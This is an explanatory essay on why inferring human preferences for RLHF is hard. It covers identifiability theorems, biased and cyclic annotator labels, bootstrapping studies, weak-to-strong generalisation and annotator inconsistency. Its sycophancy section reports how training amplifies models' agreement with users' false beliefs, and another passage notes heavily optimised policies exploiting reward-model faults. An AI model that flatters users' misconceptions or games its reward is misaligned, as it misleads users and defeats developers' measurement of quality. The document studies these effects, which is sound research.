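Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to work out how badly a system could perform because of this ignorance. Regret is the amount by which a system's behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour under the true reward. However the system acts, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible under any reward. This is a worst case, and nobody thinks that all rewards are equally plausible. But the observer needs a reason beyond what has been observed to call some of them implausible.

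### Why simplicity and more data don't help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this approach also works for inferring preferences. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Any program that describes a planner and a reward can also produce the person's behaviour, with one more instruction to run the planner on the reward. The behaviour is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest explanation of it.
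2. A few more lines turn a program for the behaviour into any of the three explanations in the table. All three are therefore close to the simplest explanation possible.
3. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to a program's length. Whatever the true explanation is, an explanation with exactly the opposite reward is about as simple.

The result depends on the programming language, since somebody could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character. It holds for languages that can briefly express basic operations such as picking the largest number from a list.

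Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is more complex than the trivial ones, because it has to state how far each choice departs from what the person wants. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to include the size of each such effect. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but even if it is wrong, choosing the simplest explanation still can't distinguish a reward from its opposite.

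Observing people in more situations doesn't help either, because the observer in the theorem already knows what a person would do in every situation. Asking people which of their choices were mistakes produces more behaviour that needs interpreting, and people's answers about their own values change with the order of the questions. Yet people constantly judge one another's wishes and errors, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A machine would need some of these assumptions too, and a few simple ones might be enough.

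Paul Christiano, later the first author of the 2017 paper that brought human comparisons to deep learning, had reached a similar conclusion in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Even then, someone would have to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and Christiano saw almost no progress on that problem. Machine learning normally selects the model that predicts best, but a model that predicts a person perfectly also reproduces all of the person's mistakes. To do better than the person, a system needs a model of those mistakes to determine which parts of the behaviour to discard and which to keep. Christiano calls this model "the main affair" and doubts that it is any easier to write than a complete model of human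 behaviour.

Christiano accepts that simple models of error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. The choice formula in RLHF is one of these simple models, since it allows only for random error. Three small calculations, all with β = 1, show how the formula treats other kinds of inconsistency.

### A cycle disappears

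Suppose annotators choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and C over A 70% of the time, with equal numbers of labels for each pair. The best-fitting rewards for A, B and C are then equal. Raising A's reward slightly above the others would improve the predictions for A against B but worsen those for A against C by the same amount. The same is true of B and C, and the loss has only one minimum, up to a constant added to all three rewards.

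The reward model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, as it would for three answers that nobody could tell apart. Its average loss is 0.69, compared with 0.61 for a table of the three true percentages. A developer could notice this difference only with repeated labels for the same pairs, which are rare.

Groups with different rankings can produce a circular majority even when every person is consistent. But a person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities here, so if everyone were consistent, the three rates couldn't all be above two thirds. If all three rates are 70%, at least one annotator in ten must have given circular answers.

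The result also depends on which pairs annotators label. If the developer never asks them to compare A with C, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly, with a gap of 0.85 for each. It then predicts that annotators would choose A over C 84% of the time, but they would do so only 30% of the time.

### A shared bias becomes a reward

Suppose that annotators in a hurry choose a confident wrong answer over a correct one 70% of the time, but would do so only 20% of the time if they checked the facts. Labels from hurried annotators give the wrong answer a reward advantage of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Careful labels would give the correct answer an advantage of about 1.39.

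With 100 hurried labels, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage runs from about 0.4 to 1.3, and with 10,000 it narrows to 0.80 to 0.89. The extra labels only make the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. Careful labels help, but the correct answer comes out ahead only when they make up more than 40% of the total.

Developers often check quality by measuring how often annotators agree, but high agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. In this example, two careful annotators agree 68% of the time and two hurried ones agree 58% of the time, so the careful ones score higher. If hurry raised the error rate to 90%, hurried annotators would agree 82% of the time and score higher than careful ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues more generally that annotators' state of mind depends on working conditions they share, so their errors may be correlated and agreement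 checks won't remove them.

Trained reward models are also more sensitive to some wrong labels than to others. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on a public dataset with some of its labels reversed. Reversing 16% of the labels at random halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers in a model with 86 million parameters, while a model with 2 billion required 33%. When Wu instead chose which 30% of the labels to reverse, reversing the closest calls almost destroyed the signal, while reversing the clearest cases left most of it intact. The overall share of wrong labels is therefore a poor guide to the damage, and people probably make most of their errors on close calls.

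### Optimisation can exceed the annotators' error rate

The last calculation shows how the hurried labels affect the final stage of training. In the policy formula, λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If only the two answers are possible and the starting model gives the wrong one 30% of the time, the trained policy's odds of giving the wrong answer are 3/7 × (7/3)^(1/λ). The table also includes a starting model that gives the wrong answer only 1% of the time.

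| λ | Wrong answers after training, from 30% | Wrong answers after training, from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 99.95% | 98% |

At λ = 0.5, the first policy's error rate happens to match the annotators' rate of 70%, and with any weaker penalty it is higher. So RLHF doesn't exactly copy human error. Starting from a better model protects against that error, but a weak enough penalty removes the protection.

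### When biased labels amplify sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this last result. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The analysis covers one form of it, agreement with a false belief that the user has expressed or implied. For any such prompt, ideal training changes the share of answers that agree with the user by

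p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the starting model's share of agreeing answers, m₁ is the average of exp(r/λ) over its agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers, and Z is the average over all its answers. In the example above, with λ = 1, p is 0.3, m₁ is 7/3, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.4. The share of agreeing answers therefore rises by 0.2, from 30% to 50%.

Sycophancy therefore grows exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. When the penalty is strong, it grows if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. When the penalty is weak, a few answers with very high rewards can determine whether it grows. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0, while 95% of agreeing answers score −1 and 5% score 4, so agreeing answers have a lower average score. If the starting model gives both kinds equally often, training at λ = 5 lowers the share of agreeing answers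 from 50% to 47%, but training at λ = 1 raises it to 75%. A developer who tested only the average scores, or only a lightly trained policy, would wrongly expect training at λ = 1 to reduce sycophancy.

The factor p(1 − p) is small when the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its knowledge is effectively unaffected by the amplification. That holds for moderate penalties, but in the table above, a model that starts out agreeing with false beliefs 1% of the time ends up agreeing 98% of the time when λ is 0.1.

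Let B be the average log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing answer, taken over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. If the choice formula describes the annotators correctly, agreeing answers get the higher average reward exactly when B is positive. B can be negative even when annotators usually prefer agreement. Suppose there are ten agreeing answers, and annotators prefer nine of them to the correction 60% of the time but the tenth only 1% of the time. B is then slightly negative, because the strong preference for the correction over the tenth answer outweighs the weak preferences for the other nine.

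If the formula is wrong about the annotators, there is still a guarantee:

average reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting choice rates for these pairs, and all true and predicted rates lie between δ and 1 − δ. When B is 0.85 and δ is 0.1, agreement is sure to get the higher average reward if ε is below about 7.6 percentage points.

These theorems assume unlimited labels, a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores, and perfect optimisation. Real training has none of these, so Shapira and colleagues also tested the prediction. They took many questions that came with a user's mistaken belief, generated 64 answers agreeing with the belief and 64 correcting it for each question, and scored the answers with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then generated several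 answers per prompt with another model and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others, which were the majority.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators might prefer agreement because agreeing answers seem kinder, or because the annotators may share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter, sycophancy should be worse when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers, but this remains a conjecture. The researchers also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. To apply the penalty, a developer has to know which of the user's beliefs are false, and the preference labels don't contain that information.

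### How wrong the model of the chooser can be

No model of human choice is perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging result and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

The discouraging theorem covers actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model of the person and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like in every situation. Each observed action is the one this person was most likely to take, yet the squared error of the inferred reward is more than half the largest error possible.

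The proof relies on a narrow spike in people's choices that the observer doesn't know about. In one example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and people with one unusual reward are a billion times more drawn to a tiny interval around the number that the observer happened to see. If the interval is narrow enough, the spike barely changes their overall behaviour. But it makes the observed number strong evidence of the unusual reward, and the observer will miss that evidence. Hong and colleagues point out that such a person is contrived, since the spike has to be exactly where the observed data is.

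The encouraging theorem excludes spikes by assuming strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the parameters of the reward, must curve downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some positive number c. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most 2/c times the average divergence between the person's actual behaviour and the model's prediction of it. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. Most simple models of choice satisfy the log-concavity condition, but Hong and colleagues found an easy navigation task in which it fails.

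They also tested the relationship by having ten people play a game in which they had to land a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then tried to infer the pad's position using models of the players that ranged from near-optimal pilots to the imitation itself. More accurate models produced smaller errors. This is good evidence that ordinary human biases aren't like the contrived spike. But the researchers were inferring a single unknown number, and a reward model for language can go wrong in far more ways.

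The bound also doesn't help with hurried annotators. If their careful preference is the true one, the choice formula predicts that they will pick the wrong answer 20% of the time, but they pick it 70% of the time. With such a large error in the model of the chooser, we should expect a large error in the reward.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which of an observer's errors about how a person chooses are harmless. They consider a finite set of situations and actions and assume unlimited data. If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, the inferred reward will lead to the right behaviour exactly when the person takes the best actions more often than any others in every situation, and takes every action at least occasionally. The person's mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. To correctly rank all possible ways of behaving, and not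 just find the best one, the observer needs the person to really be Boltzmann-rational, and can be wrong only about β. If the observer assumes perfect rationality, no such error is harmless. All of these standard models also fail if the observer is wrong about how heavily the person discounts the future.

RLHF needs a stronger guarantee, because the policy depends on the sizes of reward gaps as well as on which answer is best. Even the weaker guarantee can fail when a single reward function is fitted to several comparisons. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. Annotators prefer A to B and A to C 51% of the time each, and B to C 99% of the time, so the majority is right about every pair. But with equal numbers of labels for each pair, the fitted rewards put B about 0.7 above A, because B's large margin over C outweighs A's two narrow ones. The theorem still holds, because it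 applies only when some reward can reproduce the person's behaviour exactly, and no reward can reproduce these three percentages.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the numerical distance between rewards. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 doesn't change how it ranks behaviour, but the result is numerically very far from the original. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs are numerically close but rank all behaviour in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate use a measure that is zero only when two rewards produce the same ranking, and find that very mild errors in the model of the person can lead to very large errors in the reward. They also object that Hong and colleagues never establish whether strong log-concavity usually holds.

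These findings are compatible, because Skalse and Abate describe what can happen across all possible rewards, and Hong and colleagues what happens under an extra condition and in a few simple tasks. Nobody has shown which description fits RLHF better. Skalse and Abate conclude in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that psychology can make models of behaviour more accurate but never free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Developers therefore need to know how much error they can tolerate.

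### What a correct model of mistakes makes possible

Mistakes can also be informative. Suppose one answer is better than another by either 0.5 or 3. A perfect chooser picks the better answer every time in both cases, so the choices don't show how much better it is. Someone who follows the choice formula with β = 1 picks it 62% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so their error rate shows the size of the gap. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that in some tasks, a perfectly rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about which of many possible rewards they have, while a Boltzmann-rational person's choice probabilities identify it completely.

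Systematic errors can also reveal what people want. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers who either cared a lot about speed or didn't. Drivers who planned far ahead merged into traffic the same way however much they cared about speed. Short-sighted drivers merged if they cared little about speed, but swerved off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. An observer who knew how far ahead the drivers planned could eliminate about half of the initial uncertainty about the short-sighted drivers' rewards, but almost none of it for the far-sighted ones. In smaller simulated tasks, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality they tested were more informative about rewards than perfect rationality, at least at some strength.

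The advantage depends on knowing the kind of irrationality. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as merely noisy, as RLHF does, the inferences were sometimes worse than a guess made before observing any behavior. For example, a short-sighted person may go for a small nearby prize because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the small prize must be nearly as valuable as the large one. An observer who knew the type of bias, but not its exact strength, often did much better. But the people in these experiments were simulated, with biases chosen by the researchers, while the biases of real annotators would have to be discovered.

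Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn people's biases from data. Armstrong and Mindermann's result made this impossible without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also tried each of two additional assumptions, that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

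The researchers simulated people with various biases moving around small grids to collect rewards. With known rewards in 7,000 grids, they could train a neural network to imitate the person's planning, and then use the network to work out the rewards in 1,000 other grids. Without any known rewards, they first trained the network to plan optimally and then adjusted the network and the estimated rewards together. They judged each method by how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards:

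| Assumption about the person | Share of the maximum reward, averaged over all simulated people |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Unknown bias, with rewards known in some tasks | 90% |
| Unknown bias, but close to optimal | 86% |
| Unknown bias, with no optimal starting point | 3% |

Learning the bias therefore worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network planned imprecisely. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact model of their planning recovered 98% of the reward, compared with about 87% for the learned versions. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases, at least with the networks of 2019.

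The last row of the table shows that, without the optimal starting point, the method predicted people's behaviour better than the other methods did, even though the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. For an optimal person in new grids, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% when the network started out optimal. Christiano warned against choosing between methods by predictive accuracy, which here would have meant picking the one that learned almost nothing useful about what the person wanted.

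In RLHF, questions with known answers could serve the same purpose as the grids with known rewards. Developers could measure how often annotators are misled by confidently stated errors on those questions, then adjust the labels on other questions to correct for this. This would work only if annotators make the same kinds of mistake on questions whose answers nobody can check.

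## Studies in which a model of human judgement outperforms the judges

A model that learns from people's judgements can be more accurate than those people if enough of their error is random. Psychologists built such models decades before RLHF. They could check both the judges and the models against a record of the right answers, which chatbot developers often lack.

### Experts and formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula, and concluded that the formulas did better. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives a later example from the University of Oregon, where professors rated 111 graduate students in psychology some years after admission. The admissions committee's original ratings, comparable for only 23 of the students, had a correlation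 of 0.19 with the professors' ratings. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) A formula that combined test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college had a correlation of 0.38 with them.

Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, counted 136 comparisons between formulas and experts and found that the formula was almost always at least as accurate. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that formulas were only about 10% more accurate on average, but substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis.

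Dawes's explanation is that people know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings didn't predict how long the patients survived, but a formula using the features the doctors had recorded did.

These formulas had an advantage over a reward model because researchers had fitted them to actual outcomes, whereas a reward model is trained only on judgements. A closer comparison is a formula fitted only to the judge's judgements, not to the correct answers.

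### A formula fitted to the judge

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested such formulas on data Meehl had collected from 861 psychiatric patients at hospitals and clinics across the United States. About half had been diagnosed with psychosis and the rest with neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire to rate, on an 11-step scale, how likely the patient was to be psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg then found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that came closest to that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses.

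The average psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the average formula. The gain was small, but 86% of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they were based on. When Goldberg fitted each formula to a tenth of the cases and tested it on the other nine tenths, it was still more accurate than the psychologist in 72% of comparisons.

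Psychologists call this method bootstrapping. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies of it covering 52 tasks, from medical diagnosis to forecasting share prices. The models were more accurate than the judges in 42 tasks, and their correlation with the right answer was 0.07 higher on average. The gain was 0.12 for novices but 0.03 for experts, which is too small to distinguish from zero with these data.

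### What the formula removes and what it keeps

Goldberg's explanation is that judges get tired, bored or distracted, and may rate the same case differently on different days. A formula applies the judge's average rule every time.

Suppose an annotator marks answers out of ten. The annotator gives every confident answer one point too many, and mood randomly adds or subtracts two points from every mark. A confident answer that deserves 6 therefore gets a 5 or a 9. A model fitted to many such marks predicts their average, 7. The annotator's average squared error is 5 and the model's is 1, because averaging removes the effect of mood but not the bias towards confidence.

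If this answer is compared with a hesitant one that deserves 8, the annotator gives the hesitant answer a 6 or a 10 and ranks it higher three times out of four. The model gives the hesitant answer 8 and the other 7, so it always ranks the hesitant answer higher. But if the hesitant answer deserves only 6.5, the annotator gives it 4.5 or 8.5 and ranks it higher one time in four, and the model never does. With the noise removed, the model always gives the ranking that the annotator usually gives, whether that ranking is right or wrong. Whether removing the noise helps overall therefore depends on how often the bias is large enough to reverse the correct ranking.

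*Judgmental Bootstrapping*, a review of the method, describes a study in which experts rated 500 ears of corn and largely agreed with one another. A formula fitted to a typical expert predicted the experts' ratings well but correlated only weakly with the actual yield. The experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear, and the formula reproduced this error. Anyone who had measured only how well the experts agreed, or how well the formula predicted their ratings, would have thought that both the experts and the formula were good.

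A formula that removes the noise from judges' ratings can also remove some sound judgement. In Goldberg's data, the average psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with the output of their own formula, which had an accuracy of 0.31. If the rest of each rating had been pure noise, the psychologists' accuracy would have been about 0.31 × 0.77, or 0.24. It was actually 0.28, so the formula left out some sound judgement, but it was still more accurate than the psychologists because it left out more noise.

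The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.35, higher than a model of a typical psychologist achieved. A formula fitted to this average did slightly worse, at 0.33, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the noise. RLHF combines averaging and modelling, since a reward model usually learns from many annotators. We should therefore expect the reward model to be more reliable than a single annotator, but not necessarily more accurate than a panel of annotators judging the same answers.

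Dawes raised a more serious doubt about what these models learn from experts. If a formula succeeds by extracting an expert's valid rule, the expert's weights should work better than arbitrary ones. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested this by choosing weights at random, fixing only whether each fact should count for or against. They also tried giving every fact the same weight. The table shows the average correlation with the right answer:

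| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses, set by a formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

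Models with random weights did about as well as models with the judges' own weights, and models with equal weights did better in every task. One reason is that different positive weights often give similar totals. If X and Y are unrelated and vary equally, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8. So consistency explains why the models beat the judges, but these studies give little evidence that the judges' weights were worth copying. The judges' useful contribution was knowing which facts mattered and in which direction.

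These results are encouraging for RLHF in one respect, since even crude human judgements may be enough to point a model in the right direction. But the psychologists' formulas had only a few inputs, nearly all of them relevant, and could only add them up. A reward model takes the whole answer as input and can pick up irrelevant features such as length or a confident tone, so it can represent many more of the annotators' systematic errors than a formula with 11 weights.

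### Summaries that annotators preferred to human ones

The best-known early case of RLHF outperforming people is an OpenAI project, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers took Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary, and trained language models to imitate these summaries. They then applied RLHF, using 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries.

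Annotators preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate, 43% of the time. An RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters did better than both. Its summaries tended to be longer, but annotators still preferred them to the Reddit users' summaries about 65% of the time after the researchers adjusted for length. In a separate test, annotators gave its summaries top marks for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the Reddit users' summaries.

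This result shows that RLHF can produce better work than the examples it starts from, at least in the annotators' opinion. Goldberg's formulas made better judgements than the people they imitated, whereas this model outperformed the writers, with the annotators' judgement as the standard of success. If judging is easier than writing, a model can do this without improving on anyone's judgement. The writers were also ordinary Reddit users, and Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality human writing for comparison.

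The researchers trained the annotators, answered their questions and monitored their work so that their opinions would be meaningful. Annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The annotators were therefore unlikely to be rewarding something the researchers would have considered obviously bad, but both groups could have made the same error.

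In a test with a clearer right answer, the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, and the larger reward model preferred the original 97% of the time. Annotators also edited summaries to improve them. When an improvement made the summary shorter, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model did so only 63% of the time. The reward model was therefore more biased towards length than the annotators were, which Goldberg's account of a model as the judge without the noise wouldn't predict. Such faults mattered more under optimisation. Policies improved with light training against an earlier reward model, but with heavy training that model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with what people preferred.

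InstructGPT's gains in truthfulness are better evidence because the questions had known answers, but the comparison was with the model before this training. Neither project tested whether the trained model answered such questions better than its annotators could.

### Strong students with weak teachers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves, using a small language model in place of the people. They trained this weak teacher on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger student on those labels, including the wrong ones. They also trained a copy of the student on correct answers to see how well it could have done.

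They measure how much of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling the student recovers. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, a student trained on the teacher's labels gets 70%, and a student trained on correct answers gets 80% (the ceiling), then the first student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also get 60% and recover none of the gap.

The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 sets of language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, recovery ranged from almost nothing with the smallest teachers to over 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. The researchers also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and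 the largest student, this raised typical recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

The third test was closest to RLHF, and its results were much worse. The teacher was a small reward model trained on the human comparisons used for ChatGPT, and students trained on its predictions usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. The "correct answers" in this test were themselves human preferences, so a perfect student would have predicted the annotators' choices, mistakes included. The better results on language tasks and chess are therefore evidence of how well a student can learn the truth from a teacher that makes mistakes, while this result is evidence of how well it can recover human preferences from a model that predicts them imperfectly.

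Burns and colleagues also tested the noise-removal explanation by giving students labels with the same number of errors but different error patterns. Students became much more accurate than their labels when the errors were random. They improved little when the teacher used a subset of the student's own features, which made its mistakes easy for the student to reproduce. In another test, they added the teacher's opinion to each question, which made imitation trivial. Average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and was only about 5% even with the confidence method.

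Burns and colleagues point out a problem with the analogy to people. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so a very capable one may find human errors much easier to predict than the students in these experiments found their teachers' errors. However, the larger students in the experiments copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than the smaller ones did.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, turn this pattern into a theorem for a simple kind of student. The teacher's error has a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. The student inherits all of the first part and none of the second, so

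student's error = error with perfect labels + representable part of the teacher's error

where all errors are average squared errors. Suppose the teacher's error is 5 and the student would have an error of 1 even with perfect labels. If the student can represent only 1 of the teacher's 5, it ends up with an error of 2 and beats the teacher. If it can represent 4, it ends up with 5 and gains nothing. The teacher is equally accurate in both cases. In the earlier example, a model that can represent mood but not tone would inherit the wrong part of the annotator's marks, although no reward model sees the annotator's mood.

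Li and Cai also prove that comparing several teachers' labels reveals how their errors differ but not what the errors have in common, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Identifying the shared error requires some correct answers or reliable knowledge of how the teachers learned. The theorem covers students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels they are trained on, which language models trained in the usual way do not satisfy.

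### What the student already knows

A student can outperform its teacher by adding knowledge of its own, as well as by removing noise. Goldberg's formulas had no knowledge of psychiatry beyond what was in the psychologists' ratings, but a large language model has already learned a great deal from its training text. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes weak-to-strong gains to this complementary knowledge. In its example, a student with 60% accuracy reaches 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%. Out of 100 questions, the teacher gets 30 wrong. If the student could originally answer 20 of those 30, the two together knew the answers to 90 questions, but if it could answer none of them, the two together knew only 70.

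A newer experiment suggests how much the student brings. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, used small models with about a billion parameters or fewer to teach much larger ones. They trained a separate network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether each of its labels was correct, and kept only the labels that seemed most reliable. The table shows average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests for the largest student in each of two model families:

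| | OLMo 2 student | Qwen3 student |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Student trained on randomly chosen labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Student trained on the most trusted labels | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Student trained on correct answers | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Both students far outperformed their teachers before training on any labels, so their improvement during training is a better measure of what they learned than whether they beat the teacher. The OLMo 2 student improved by less than one percentage point with unfiltered labels and by about seven with filtered labels, almost as much as with correct answers. This is a large advance on the 2023 results, in which students in many settings fell well short of those trained on correct answers.

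However, Uzunoğlu and colleagues had to train the filter on a different multiple-choice test with known answers. The filter also worked on new tests of the same kind, but it became less reliable when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also needs to read the teacher's activations, which developers can't do with human annotators.

If RLHF works partly by drawing out knowledge already in the model, annotators needn't know the right answer to every question. They may only need to reward truthfulness often enough for the model to answer truthfully on questions they couldn't judge. But the model can also generalise from whatever else annotators tend to like, and these experiments don't guarantee that it will learn to be truthful.

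### Gains that don't come from human preferences

Models can surpass the people who train them, but much of their recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from a different kind of reward than human preferences. Lambert separates preference training, which mostly affects style and improves ability to a lesser extent, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. Developers of the open model Tülu 3 added this method to the usual training recipe, and DeepSeek then used it on a larger scale to train its reasoning model R1.

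A verifiable reward doesn't depend on which answer annotators find more convincing, so their misconceptions can't make a wrong answer score well. A proof checker, for example, can accept a model's proof even if no annotator could have found it. People can still introduce errors by writing a bad test or entering the wrong solution. A model's success on tasks with verifiable rewards is therefore weak evidence that preference labels can train it to outperform its annotators.

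Where no program can check the answer, developers usually have to measure improvement by asking more people, who may share the original annotators' errors.

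## Experiments on the people who give feedback

When people's judgements both train a model and measure its progress, it matters whether a person would give the same judgement twice. The calculations above used invented annotators, but experiments on real people can measure how often judgements change and what changes them.

### Asking the same person again

People often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the same people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found little correlation on several issues. Many respondents apparently had no view but answered anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. A constructed preference is also formed on the spot, but it reflects something the person cares about.

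Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for non-attitudes in two public datasets. Most RLHF datasets can't be used for this, because the same person rarely judges the same output twice. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful a prompt was, both on a 100-point scale. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

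These percentages depend heavily on the threshold. Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. If the shifts follow a bell curve, about 32% of them will be larger than one standard deviation, whatever its size. The standard deviation itself is more informative, since 15 points is a lot on a 100-point scale.

Some of the inconsistent pairs may also reflect real differences between the paired items. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses, so in the other 71 the person may have liked one response more. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 observations come from pairs in which the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. The remaining 281 come from three pairs that they considered equivalent. Among these, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points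 and 17% by more than 30.

The extreme cases are harder to explain away. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and scored the response 10, 50 and 100. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

Ghafouri and colleagues then classified the 44 inconsistent pairs in PRISM in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical:

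| Classification | Cases | Example of one person's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 89 and 15 for a correct answer about the rules of geocaching |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artifact, such as careless reading | 4 | 47 and 1 for a response that only repeated the user's words |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a political statement |

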